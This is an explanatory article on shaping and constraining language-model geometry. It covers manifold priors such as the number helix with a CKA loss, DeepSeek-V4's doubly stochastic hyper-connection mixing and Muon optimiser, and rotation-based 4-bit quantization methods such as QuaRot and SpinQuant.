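Steering changes a model's activations after training. A developer could instead shape them during training by adding a term to the loss, as Liu and colleagues did to spread activations apart. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) go further by prescribing a shape for each concept. They take shapes that interpretability researchers have found in trained models, such as the helix for numbers, and add a loss term, which they call a manifold prior, to pull a new model's representations towards them. If a model will need the shape for some task anyway, supplying it early might help the model learn the task sooner.

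### Scoring the match between two shapes

The extra loss needs a score for how closely a set of activations matches the target. Hong and colleagues use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing the representations of different networks.

CKA compares the relations between items instead of their coordinates. One subtracts the average activation, takes the dot product of every pair of items, and writes the results in a table K. The same procedure on the target's points gives a second table, L. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

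CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of items. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − CKA.

Suppose the target places 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock around a circle of radius 1. Each hour has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the hour opposite.

| Arrangement of the activations | CKA | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same circle, at any size and tilt | 1 | 0 |
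| The four hours in order along a straight line | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| A circle with 3 and 6 swapped | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shifting activations, rotating them or scaling them evenly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them in one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by any reversible linear transformation, including stretches, would be useless when there are at least as many dimensions as items, because practically all representations would get the same score. Hong and colleagues ran into this problem with their first loss, which used a fitted linear map from activations to the target. Such a map can send the activations for 90 numbers in 4,096 dimensions to any arrangement, even a scrambled one, so the loss did not constrain the shape and the choice of target made little difference.

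### The helix and its shuffled twin

For numbers up to 99, the target is the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line. It has eight coordinates rather than nine, because the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number. For numbers up to 999, Hong and colleagues add a circle of period 1,000. Training then minimises

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average of 1 − CKA over the chosen layers)

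where λ sets the strength of the prior. The target gives the position of each number and doesn't mention any sums.

The control uses a shuffled helix, in which 47 might get the point that belongs to 812. The cloud of points looks the same and the extra loss is on the same scale, but 47 and 48 are no longer neighbours. If any extra loss of this kind helped, the shuffled helix would help too.

### Learning to add from scratch

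Hong and colleagues trained small models with OLMo-2's architecture on 300 million tokens of web text. Every 500 tokens or so, they inserted one addition problem with numbers up to 999, so arithmetic made up 2% of the tokens. They applied the prior to the numbers in these problems from 5% to 40% of the way through training. The table gives accuracy on problems that were not in the training data, averaged over all of training and over eight runs. For the models with and without the prior, they used the learning rate that worked best for each.

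| Parameters | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

Accuracy averaged over training mostly measures how early a model learns. If one model jumps from 0 to 100% a fifth of the way through training and another does so four fifths of the way through, their averages are 80% and 20%, although both end at 100%. With 7% arithmetic and a single learning rate, for example, a prior on the numbers in web text raised average accuracy from 56.2% to 85.8%, but final accuracy only from 93.9% to 100%.

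The prior also raised average accuracy by 22.8 to 36.1 points at all nine model sizes that Hong and colleagues tried with 7% arithmetic, from 53 million to 1.07 billion parameters. Every run with the prior beat the paired run without it.

The shuffled helix was tested only at 53 million parameters. With 2% arithmetic and one learning rate for all models, the correct helix raised the score by 62.0 points and the shuffled one lowered it by 1.8. With 7% arithmetic, the shuffled helix lowered it by 23.6. The benefit therefore depends on giving each number its proper place. But the shuffled helix imposes a wrong shape, so the comparison doesn't show how much a neutral extra loss would have helped.

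The gain grew somewhat with model size when every model was trained on the same 300 million tokens. This is weak evidence that the method would help much larger models, because the models with the prior stayed at about 90% regardless of size, while larger models without it did worse on so little data. When larger models also got more data, the gain showed no consistent trend.

More training also narrows the gap. With four times as many tokens, the 53-million-parameter model averaged 68.7% without the prior and 85.1% with it, which reduced the prior's lead from about 51 points to 16.5. With the prior, the model first reached 90% accuracy 2.1 times sooner, but it reached the point where it stayed above 90% only 1.1 to 1.2 times sooner.

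### What the helix supplies

The OLMo-2 tokenizer gives each number up to 999 its own token. The token for 47 doesn't indicate that 47 is four tens and seven units, so the model has to learn this from text. Hong and colleagues think the helix helps mainly by supplying this place-value structure.

Changing the tokenizer is a simpler way to help a model learn addition than adding a prior. A model with no prior reached 90% accuracy on two-digit addition after 31 million training tokens when numbers were split into single digits, compared with 205 million when each number was a single token. With whole-number tokens, models with the best priors needed 37 to 41 million. Adding a prior made little further difference with digit tokens. Some models, such as Qwen3-4B, already split numbers into single digits, so a helix prior would probably do little for their addition.

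Other targets with place value did nearly as well as the helix. One circle for each digit gave an average accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 88.2% for the helix. A designer could have chosen a target with place value without knowing about the helix, so this is a less striking success for interpretability than it first appears.

Another experiment by Hong and colleagues shows that the prior can directly supply a number's value. They kept some three-digit numbers out of every arithmetic problem, so the model learned addition from other numbers and saw these only in web text. Without a prior, it correctly answered at most about 11% of problems with held-out numbers from 700 to 999. A helix prior on the embeddings, kept on until the end of training, raised this to 99%. They also tried giving a held-out number the helix position of a different number. In seven of eight runs, the model then answered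 94 to 99% of problems with the held-out number as if it were the other number.

### Fine-tuning a larger model

The largest model that Hong and colleagues trained from scratch has about a billion parameters. To study larger ones, they fine-tuned checkpoints saved during OLMo-2's pretraining. The clearest result comes from a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model after only 9 billion tokens, when it could hardly add. They fine-tuned it on 7,000 two-digit additions.

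| | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach 50% on new problems | 4,150 | 900 |
| Accuracy after 10 passes through the problems | 61.9% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy after 30 passes | about 95% | 100% |

In the longer runs, the model with the prior reached 90% about five times sooner. The model with the shuffled helix didn't reach 50% within 10 passes. Scores on four general language benchmarks stayed within 0.7 points of the original model's.

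The advantage was shorter-lived in a copy already trained on 21 billion tokens. With the prior, that copy reached 90% after 1,150 steps instead of 3,050, but after 10 passes the two versions scored 99.8% and 98.9%.

### Testing which part of the helix matters

Fu and colleagues showed that Fourier spikes don't guarantee readable remainders, but probes can't show whether readable remainders help a model add. Hong and colleagues tested whether they do by training towards targets that contain only part of the helix. One target keeps the spikes but adds noise, so that numbers with different remainders overlap. Another loss groups numbers with the same remainder, or the same tens digit, without prescribing an overall shape. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning without a prior.

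| Target | OLMo-2 1B, 42 billion tokens | OLMo-2 7B, 42 billion tokens | OLMo-2 7B, 84 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full helix | +29.5 | +10.8 | +9.9 |
| Readable groups, no set shape | +7.3 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| Separate codes for tens and units | +10.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Only the line and the period-100 circle | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Spikes without readable remainders | −2.4 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

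Spikes alone didn't help in any of the three settings, while readable groups gave 25 to 42% of the helix's benefit. This supports the distinction that Fu and colleagues drew, and it is better evidence than a correlation. However, the target with spikes alone may have failed partly because it was so irregular. Hong and colleagues also found that ordinary noise on the helix steadily reduced its benefit, and that targets less regular than the model's own number representation did harm.

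### The shape has to suit the computation

Hong and colleagues name three conditions for a prior to help. The first is that the model's computation can use the shape. On the mod-10 circle, adding 3 rotates every number by 108 degrees. Multiplying by 3 rotates 1 by 72 degrees, to 3, but rotates 2 by 144 degrees, to 6. A helix therefore makes addition and subtraction regular but not multiplication.

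When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on all three operations together, the helix prior raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points at two early checkpoints and lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12 points. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the helix describes GPT-J's multiplication less well. Applying the prior only to the second number in addition and subtraction problems avoided most of the harm to multiplication. Hong and colleagues also tried shapes based on logarithms, prime factors and several digit codes, but found none that helped multiplication in the format they trained on.

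*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) found something similar in a much smaller network, which had one layer and learned addition modulo 97. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. Howe's prior pulled together the representations of problems in the same group. When problems were grouped by answer, 22 of 30 runs learned to solve new problems. When they were grouped by the size of their numbers, only 1 of 15 did, about the same as with random groups (0 of 20). Grouping by size is orderly and learnable, but it doesn't fit the periodic features that such networks use to add.

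### The prior has to act while the model is learning

The second condition is timing. A prior can act in the interval between when a concept's geometry develops and when the model learns to answer questions about the concept. In OLMo-2 7B, the geometry of numbers, months and hours reached half its final strength by 21 billion training tokens, but the ability to answer questions such as "three months after March" reached half strength only after 84 billion or 630 billion, depending on the concept.

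Across seven tasks, including addition, weekdays and months, the prior helped most when the model without it scored between 50 and 75%, raising accuracy by 11.7 points on average. When the model without it scored above 90%, the prior lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average. A developer who doesn't know when the prior will start or stop helping can switch it off once accuracy on the training problems passes 50%. In fine-tuning, this kept the benefit and removed most of the later harm.

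Starting too early also gives worse results. In the models trained from scratch, a prior on the numbers in web text that began 5% of the way through training brought accuracy to 90% after 86 million tokens. A prior that began at the first step needed 126 million tokens to reach the same accuracy and worsened the prediction of ordinary text about eight times as much. Hong and colleagues suggest that the prior adds little before the model has formed any representation of numbers.

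Howe also found that applying a prior briefly worked better than applying it throughout training. All ten runs succeeded when the prior acted only for the first 4% of the training budget, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times, compared with eight of ten runs and 1.25 times when it stayed on. But in that network the best window began at the first step, so the best time to start seems to depend on the task.

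### The prior has to act on the concept's own tokens

The third condition concerns which activations the prior changes. The prior worked when it changed the activations for the numbers being added, but when Hong and colleagues instead applied a helix for the *sum* to the token where the model predicts the answer, average accuracy fell from 63.9% to 31.9%. This condition is less general than the other two, because a circle on the answer token did help when they fine-tuned on weekdays and months.

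A prior that acted only on numbers in ordinary web text, not on those in arithmetic problems, still raised average accuracy on addition by 43.5 points in the 190-million-parameter model. This makes the method easier to use in practice, because a developer can find numbers in web text automatically, whereas marking the parts of every arithmetic problem in a large training set would be difficult.

The prior also has to be applied during training, because moving a trained model's activations onto the ideal helix afterwards didn't improve its addition. Moving them to the point for a wrong number cut accuracy from 49% to 2% in one checkpoint, so the model does use that part of the activation to represent numbers.

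### Six shapes at once

Hong and colleagues then trained the 53-million-parameter model with six priors together, one each for numbers, cities, countries, physical dimensions (such as length divided by time) and two small invented number systems. In one system, each item is a pair of numbers that wrap around after 6, which gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In the other, each item is a point on a 5 × 5 grid. The middle columns give accuracy averaged over training, and the last column gives the difference in accuracy at the end of training, in percentage points.

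| Concept | Target | Without priors | With six priors | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Helix | 23.6% | 70.5% | +33.9 |
| Physical dimensions | Lattice | 47.3% | 81.2% | +30.7 |
| Cities | Sphere | 86.3% | 92.6% | +3.7 |
| Countries | Sphere | 89.3% | 95.1% | +3.7 |
| Wrapping pairs | Torus | 63.0% | 85.0% | −3.0 |
| Grid points | Grid | 41.0% | 60.6% | −1.6 |

The priors didn't detectably interfere with one another. Physical dimensions gained 13.5 points more from all six priors together than from their own prior alone. This extra gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the torus and the grid, whose structure resembles that of the dimensions. The two losses at the end occurred after the priors had switched off. When the priors stayed on throughout, all six concepts finished ahead. In the 1.07-billion-parameter model, the six priors raised average accuracy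 on numbers by 49.9 points without worsening its prediction of ordinary text on average.

For every concept except numbers, however, the target encodes the answers. The city questions are about which of two cities is closer to a third, and the target is in effect a globe with the cities marked on it. These results show that a model can use a map it is given, which is different from learning faster because its representations have a helpful shape. The difference is one of degree, since the sum of two numbers also follows from their positions on the helix.

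A broader test suggests that few concepts benefit in the second way. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B on 36 kinds of concept, including letters, planets, musical keys and military ranks, each with a plausible target shape. Among targets that don't encode the answer, only the helix for numbers and the circle for months gave robust gains, of 41.6 and 21.6 points, each at one of the two checkpoints tested. The priors pulled the representations close to the target in every run, so weak priors don't explain the other failures. But the shapes were rough guesses, and for some concepts the model scored near zero or near 100% without a prior, so a benefit would have been hard to see.

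The result for months is slightly surprising, because Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. OLMo-2 may work differently, or the circle may help it convert a sum such as 14 into February, a step where Llama often failed.

### Use in released models

No released language model is known to use a manifold prior. The evidence comes from models of at most 1.07 billion parameters trained on at most 1.2 billion tokens, and from fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia. The small models were trained on at most about 23 tokens per parameter, while current large models are trained on hundreds or thousands. The benefit on addition shrinks as training gets longer, so it could largely vanish with that much training.

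The released language model closest to being trained towards a chosen shape is probably Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs announced in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining losses that tie parts of the model's representation to labelled concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But each concept in Steerling-8B is a direction, and the training doesn't arrange related concepts along a curve.

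A similar method, from *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), speeds up the training of image generators by pulling their activations towards those that a separate vision model computes for the same image. ByteDance used a "representation alignment loss" to pretrain its image generator, according to the *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). This loss copies whatever structure the other model has learned, so nobody needs to know its shape. DeepSeek-V4 does use a chosen manifold, but for the mixing between layers rather than for a concept.

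## DeepSeek-V4 and constrained mixing between layers

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek-V4, a family of open-weight models with a geometric constraint on the small matrices that mix signals between layers. DeepSeek chose the constraint to keep training stable rather than to arrange the model's concepts.

### From one stream to several

In an ordinary transformer, each attention or MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream:

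h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F(h_ℓ)

where F is whatever the layer computes. The first term, h_ℓ on its own, is the residual connection. During training, it also carries error signals back to the early layers unchanged, which makes very deep networks trainable.

A weakness of this design is that neighbouring deep layers often receive almost the same input, so each extra layer contributes less. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, tried to fix this at ByteDance by giving each token several parallel streams:

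X_(ℓ+1) = H X_ℓ + w F(r X_ℓ)

X has one row for each stream, usually four. The reading weights r combine the streams into one vector of normal width for the layer to process, and the writing weights w set how much of the layer's output goes to each stream. The 4 × 4 mixing matrix H moves information between streams. The model learns all three, and in the better-performing version it adjusts them for each token. Since the layer still processes a single vector, the extra streams add very little arithmetic.

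In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, hyper-connections made training converge 1.8 times faster and raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by 6 points. A single stream with learned weights was no better than an ordinary residual connection, and using eight streams gave little improvement over using four.

### Why free mixing is unstable

With hyper-connections, every later mixing matrix multiplies what an early layer adds to the stream, so the addition no longer stays unchanged. For example, if two streams both hold the value 1 and the mixing matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), one step turns each value into 1.1, and sixty steps turn each into 1.1⁶⁰, which is about 300. With a factor of 0.9 instead, sixty steps leave about 0.002, and the early signal practically disappears. Error signals grow or shrink in the same way during backpropagation.

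Zhu and colleagues saw no sudden jumps in training loss in their tests on 1-billion-parameter models. In *mHC* (2025), Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek reported a jump in a 27-billion-parameter model after about 12,000 training steps. They multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers together and found that the product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000.

### Mixing by averaging

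Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and each row and each column adds up to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns stream values of 10 and 2 into 7.6 and 4.4, and the mean stays at 6.

The mean survives because each column adds up to 1, so each stream's value is shared out in full. The rows prevent amplification. Since a row's entries are non-negative and add up to 1, each new value is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. The total squared length can't grow either:

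Σᵢ (Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ)² ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ² = Σⱼ xⱼ²

The first step holds because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and the second because the columns add up to 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so these guarantees hold over any number of layers. They apply only to the mixing, so a layer can still add a very large output of its own.

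The model first computes an unconstrained matrix, so mHC needs a way to convert it. It replaces each entry x with eˣ, which makes all entries positive, and then applies the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately divides each column and each row by its sum. One round looks like this for a 2 × 2 matrix:

| Step | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
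| Divide the columns | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 | 1, 1 |
| Divide the rows | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.33, 0.67 | 1, 1 | 0.93, 1.07 |

Normalizing the rows moves the column sums slightly away from 1, but a second round brings them to 0.995 and 1.005. Repeating the process leads to a matrix with rows (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63).

Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds to save time, so the columns of their matrices don't add up to exactly 1. These small errors compound over the layers, but the largest gain in their 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6, far below 3,000.

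### The 27-billion-parameter experiments

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model: one with ordinary residual connections, one with unconstrained hyper-connections and one with mHC.

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Unconstrained | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
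| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Unconstrained hyper-connections already accounted for 3.6 of the 4.5 points that mHC gained on average. The constraint mainly made training stable, and it also improved scores slightly.

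Moving four streams in and out of memory takes time even when the arithmetic is fast. Xie and colleagues reduced the added training time to 6.7% by rewriting the low-level code and overlapping some of the work.

### What DeepSeek-V4 uses

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models, both using mHC with four streams and 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp rounds. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and 43 transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 blocks. In V4-Pro, the residual state for one token is four vectors of 7,168 numbers instead of the usual one vector. Anyone who trains a probe or an SAE on this model therefore has to decide which stream or combination of streams to read.

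The report doesn't isolate what mHC contributes. It compares V4 with DeepSeek-V3.2, but V4 also has a new attention design, a new optimiser and different training data. V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most benchmarks despite being less than half the size, and any of these changes could be responsible. DeepSeek says it kept many components to reduce risk, which made the architecture "relatively complex", and that it plans to reduce later versions to the essentials.

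Training loss still spiked despite the constraint, and DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. It controlled them by capping some values inside the experts and, when a spike occurred, by temporarily routing tokens with an older copy of the model's weights. This is consistent with the mathematics, since doubly stochastic mixing does not limit what a layer adds.

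### Testing the mixing separately

Zhang, Qin and colleagues published the missing comparison in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (November 2026). They trained 15-billion-parameter models, varying both the mixing and the reading and writing weights. "Fixed" means that each layer reads the plain average of the four streams and writes its output equally to all of them. The score is an average over five benchmarks.

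| Mixing | Reading and writing weights | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | – | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Doubly stochastic | Fixed | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Doubly stochastic (mHC) | Learned | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| None | Learned | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Unconstrained | Fixed | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Unconstrained | Learned | 1.657 | 56.2 |

Constrained mixing had no effect on its own, because a layer with fixed weights receives only the mean of the streams, and doubly stochastic mixing never changes that mean. The model is then equivalent to one with an ordinary residual connection. Constrained mixing can matter only if the layers learn to treat the streams differently, and once they did, removing the mixing altogether made almost no difference.

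The same held in 30-billion-parameter models, where the average score over 14 benchmarks was 62.9 for mHC, 62.8 for the version without mixing and 59.3 for the ordinary model. The extra streams and the learned weights seem to provide the benefit, while the doubly stochastic matrix mostly keeps the mixing from doing harm, and the model could do without the mixing.

This can be reconciled with Xie and colleagues' finding that the mixing matrix accounted for most of the improvement in loss from hyper-connections, because they tested unconstrained mixing, which also worked well for Zhang and colleagues. The constraint removes the danger of mixing, but also most of its benefit.

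Training may also be more stable without the mixing. Zhang and colleagues trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the normal learning rate to provoke instability. The gradients (the error signals that determine each weight change) spiked to about 1.9 million with mHC but stayed bounded without mixing. This test was extreme, though, and DeepSeek trained V4 successfully with mHC. Zhang and colleagues were also arguing for their own design, which has no mixing and shares work between neighbouring layers. At the largest width they timed, it added 2.4% to training time, compared with about 7% for mHC.

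Other developers have made the same choice. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4 preview has several streams but no mixing. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen team dropped the mixing matrix from the four-stream Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to reduce memory traffic during text generation.

Adding more streams could still be worthwhile. *xHC* (2026) found that expanding mHC beyond four streams brings smaller gains and much more overhead. However, a design with 16 streams, of which each layer updates only four, beat mHC by 4.0 points on average in an 18-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues found that this design added 27.7% to training time.

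### A shape with corners

The "manifold" in mHC's name is a loose term for the set of doubly stochastic matrices. This set is a polytope, a solid with flat sides, called the Birkhoff polytope, whereas a smooth closed manifold, such as a circle, has no ends or corners. For two streams, every such matrix has rows (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p) with p between 0 and 1, so the set is a line segment. At one end the matrix leaves the streams unchanged, and at the other it swaps them. For four streams, the set is a nine-dimensional solid with 24 corners, one for each ordering of the streams.

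This shape helps to explain why constrained mixing does so little. At any of its corners, the streams may change places, but they don't mix. *cmHC* (2026) studies a variant of mHC that builds each matrix as a weighted average of the 24 reorderings. Training usually starts close to the corner that leaves every stream in place, and the matrices tend to stay there. When the researchers started close to a different corner, the matrices stayed near that one. This suggests that training barely moves the matrices from where they start, rather than that the first corner is best.

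Strong mixing has the opposite problem of making the streams too similar. A matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) preserves the mean of two streams but shrinks the difference between them to 80% of its size. After 20 such steps, only about 1% of the difference remains unless the layers add new differences, and two nearly identical streams are little more useful than one. *cmHC* therefore proposes forcing a moderate amount of mixing in the early layers only, and reports lower training loss in models of up to 300 billion parameters. It is still unsettled whether to encourage mixing or abandon it, but abandoning it is simpler, and two other developers have already adopted that option.

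### Constraining updates and weights

DeepSeek-V4 also uses geometry in its optimiser, the procedure that turns error signals into changes to the weights. A weight matrix, or a proposed change to one, stretches vectors by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. If a proposed change has singular values of 10 and 0.1, one direction dominates it. The Muon optimiser keeps the directions but sets all the singular values to about 1, so that the change acts equally strongly in each.

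Computing the singular values directly would be slow. DeepSeek instead scales the matrix down and applies a short formula ten times. In the last two steps, the formula changes each singular value σ to

2σ − 1.5σ³ + 0.5σ⁵

which turns 0.8 into 0.996 in a single step. DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon for most of its weights and an older optimiser, AdamW, for the rest, including the embeddings. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses Muon as well.

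Muon constrains each change to the weights, but the weights themselves can drift anywhere as the changes add up. Bernstein (2025), in *Modular Manifolds*, proposes constraining the weights too. The method keeps a weight matrix on the Stiefel manifold, which here means the set of matrices whose singular values are all 1. For square matrices, these are the rotations and reflections. The Stiefel manifold is smooth and closed, unlike the set of doubly stochastic matrices. The optimiser takes each step along the flat surface that touches the manifold at the current point, so that the learning rate corresponds to the distance the weights move. Bernstein expects such constraints to stop weights from growing out of control and to make a network's behaviour more predictable, but notes that constraining weights was not common practice in large-scale training.

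nGPT, a design that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA proposed in 2024, goes further. It keeps the embeddings, the activations and the vectors that make up the weight matrices at length 1, which places them all on a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere in many dimensions. Each layer moves the activation a short way towards its own output and then rescales it to length 1. The sphere fixes the length of an activation but leaves the model free to arrange its concepts anywhere on the surface. DeepSeek-V4 uses neither nGPT's design nor Bernstein's weight constraint.

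## Rotating activations to compress a running model

Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves a model's output unchanged. Engineers use such rotations to run models in less memory, without needing to know what any direction represents.

### Storing numbers in few bits

A released model usually stores each weight in 16 bits, so 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of levels. With 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 4 gigabytes. It often runs faster too, because chips can spend more time fetching numbers than multiplying them.

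Four bits can distinguish 16 values. A common scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, with one step size for the whole vector:

step = (largest absolute value) / 7
stored number = x / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

For the vector (8, 0.4, −0.4, 0.4), the largest entry sets the step at 8/7, or about 1.14. Dividing by the step and rounding turns the first entry into 7 and the other three into 0, since 0.4/1.14 is only 0.35. Multiplying by the step again gives (8, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 3 × 0.4² = 0.48.

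Activations in language models often have very large values in a few particular coordinates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured the kurtosis of activations in Llama 2 7B, which is about 3 for values that follow a bell curve and rises when there are extreme outliers. In many layers it was over 200. Giving each coordinate its own quantization step would solve the problem, but most hardware doesn't support this.

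### Spreading a large value over all coordinates

The remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding it. A convenient choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For four dimensions, one such matrix is ½ times

1, 1, 1, 1
1, −1, 1, −1
1, 1, −1, −1
1, −1, −1, 1

The factor of ½ keeps the length of every vector the same. (Some Hadamard matrices are strictly reflections, but engineers call them rotations too.) Multiplying the example vector by this matrix gives (4.2, 3.4, 4.2, 4.2). The step is now 4.2/7 = 0.6, and rounding changes only the second entry, from 3.4 to 3.6. The squared error is 0.04, a twelfth of the error without rotation. Rotating back gives (8.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3), so the small entries are no longer lost to rounding.

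A fixed Hadamard matrix can also create outliers. The one above turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates before the rotation makes this very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

### Cancelling the rotation

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used this idea to run Llama 2 models with weights, activations and stored attention data all in 4 bits. Suppose a layer reads the residual stream h by computing Wh. If the stream holds the rotated vector Rh instead, one replaces W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation:

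(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

The layer then computes exactly what it did before. Matrices that write to the stream get an extra factor of R, so their output matches the rotated stream. These changes happen once, before the model runs, and add no computation afterwards.

Transformers rescale each activation before a layer uses it, usually with RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the activation by a multiple of its length, and rotation doesn't change the length. But RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so the engineer has to move these factors into the next weight matrix before rotating the activations.

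Rotating the stream doesn't change the activations inside a layer, which have outliers of their own. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its input doesn't give the same result as rotating its output. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore apply another rotation after the nonlinear function, while the model is running, and build its reverse into the next weight matrix. They also rotate queries and keys as the model runs, because the model adds information about token positions after computing these vectors. With a fast algorithm, a Hadamard rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 49,000 additions and subtractions, compared with about 17 million multiplications for an arbitrary rotation.

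| Model | Accuracy in 16 bits | Accuracy with QuaRot in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.1% | 76.0% |

These are averages over six tasks, and the largest model lost the least. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose from 5.47 to 6.10 in the 7B model. SmoothQuant, an earlier method without rotation, raised it to 83 at 4 bits.

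### Searching for a good rotation

The choice of rotation affects the model's output only after rounding. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst. Among random Hadamard matrices, the gap was still 6 points.

SpinQuant searches for a good rotation instead of picking one at random. The search takes place on the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices to which Bernstein proposed confining a model's weights. An ordinary training step would leave this set, so Liu and colleagues use a step that always produces another rotation:

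R_new = (I − ½αY)⁻¹ (I + ½αY) R

I is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged, and α is the learning rate. Y comes from the gradient and is skew-symmetric, so swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. In two dimensions, if ½αY has off-diagonal entries of 0.1 and −0.1, the formula rotates R by 11.4 degrees without stretching it. The second factor alone would rotate it by 5.7 degrees and stretch it by 0.5%, and such stretches would add up over many steps.

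The search took 100 steps on 800 text samples, or about half an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model. The result beat the best of the 100 random rotations. With everything in 4 bits, Llama 2 7B scored 64.0% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 66.9% before quantization. Llama 3 8B scored 65.5% with SpinQuant and 63.3% with QuaRot, compared with 69.6% before quantization.

Rounding weakens the search because it makes the objective jump. A tiny change in the rotation usually leaves the stored numbers unchanged, but occasionally pushes one to the next level. *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization* (2025) found that SpinQuant's objective kept oscillating even with ten times as many steps, and proposes calculating the rotation with a formula instead. However, Liu and colleagues got similar accuracy from different random starts, so the search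 can evidently find a good rotation without converging.

Meta, where SpinQuant originated, released compressed versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B for phones, some of them made with SpinQuant (*Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint*, October 2024). The compressed models were 56% smaller on average and ran two to four times as fast.

### Compressing the key-value cache

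While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes up about 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, nearly as much as the weights.

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) compresses the cache with a random rotation. It first scales each vector to length 1 and stores the original length separately. After the rotation, each coordinate follows almost the same bell curve, whatever the original vector was, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 in 128 dimensions. Because the curve is known in advance, one can calculate the best rounding levels once and use them for every vector, without studying the model's activations first.

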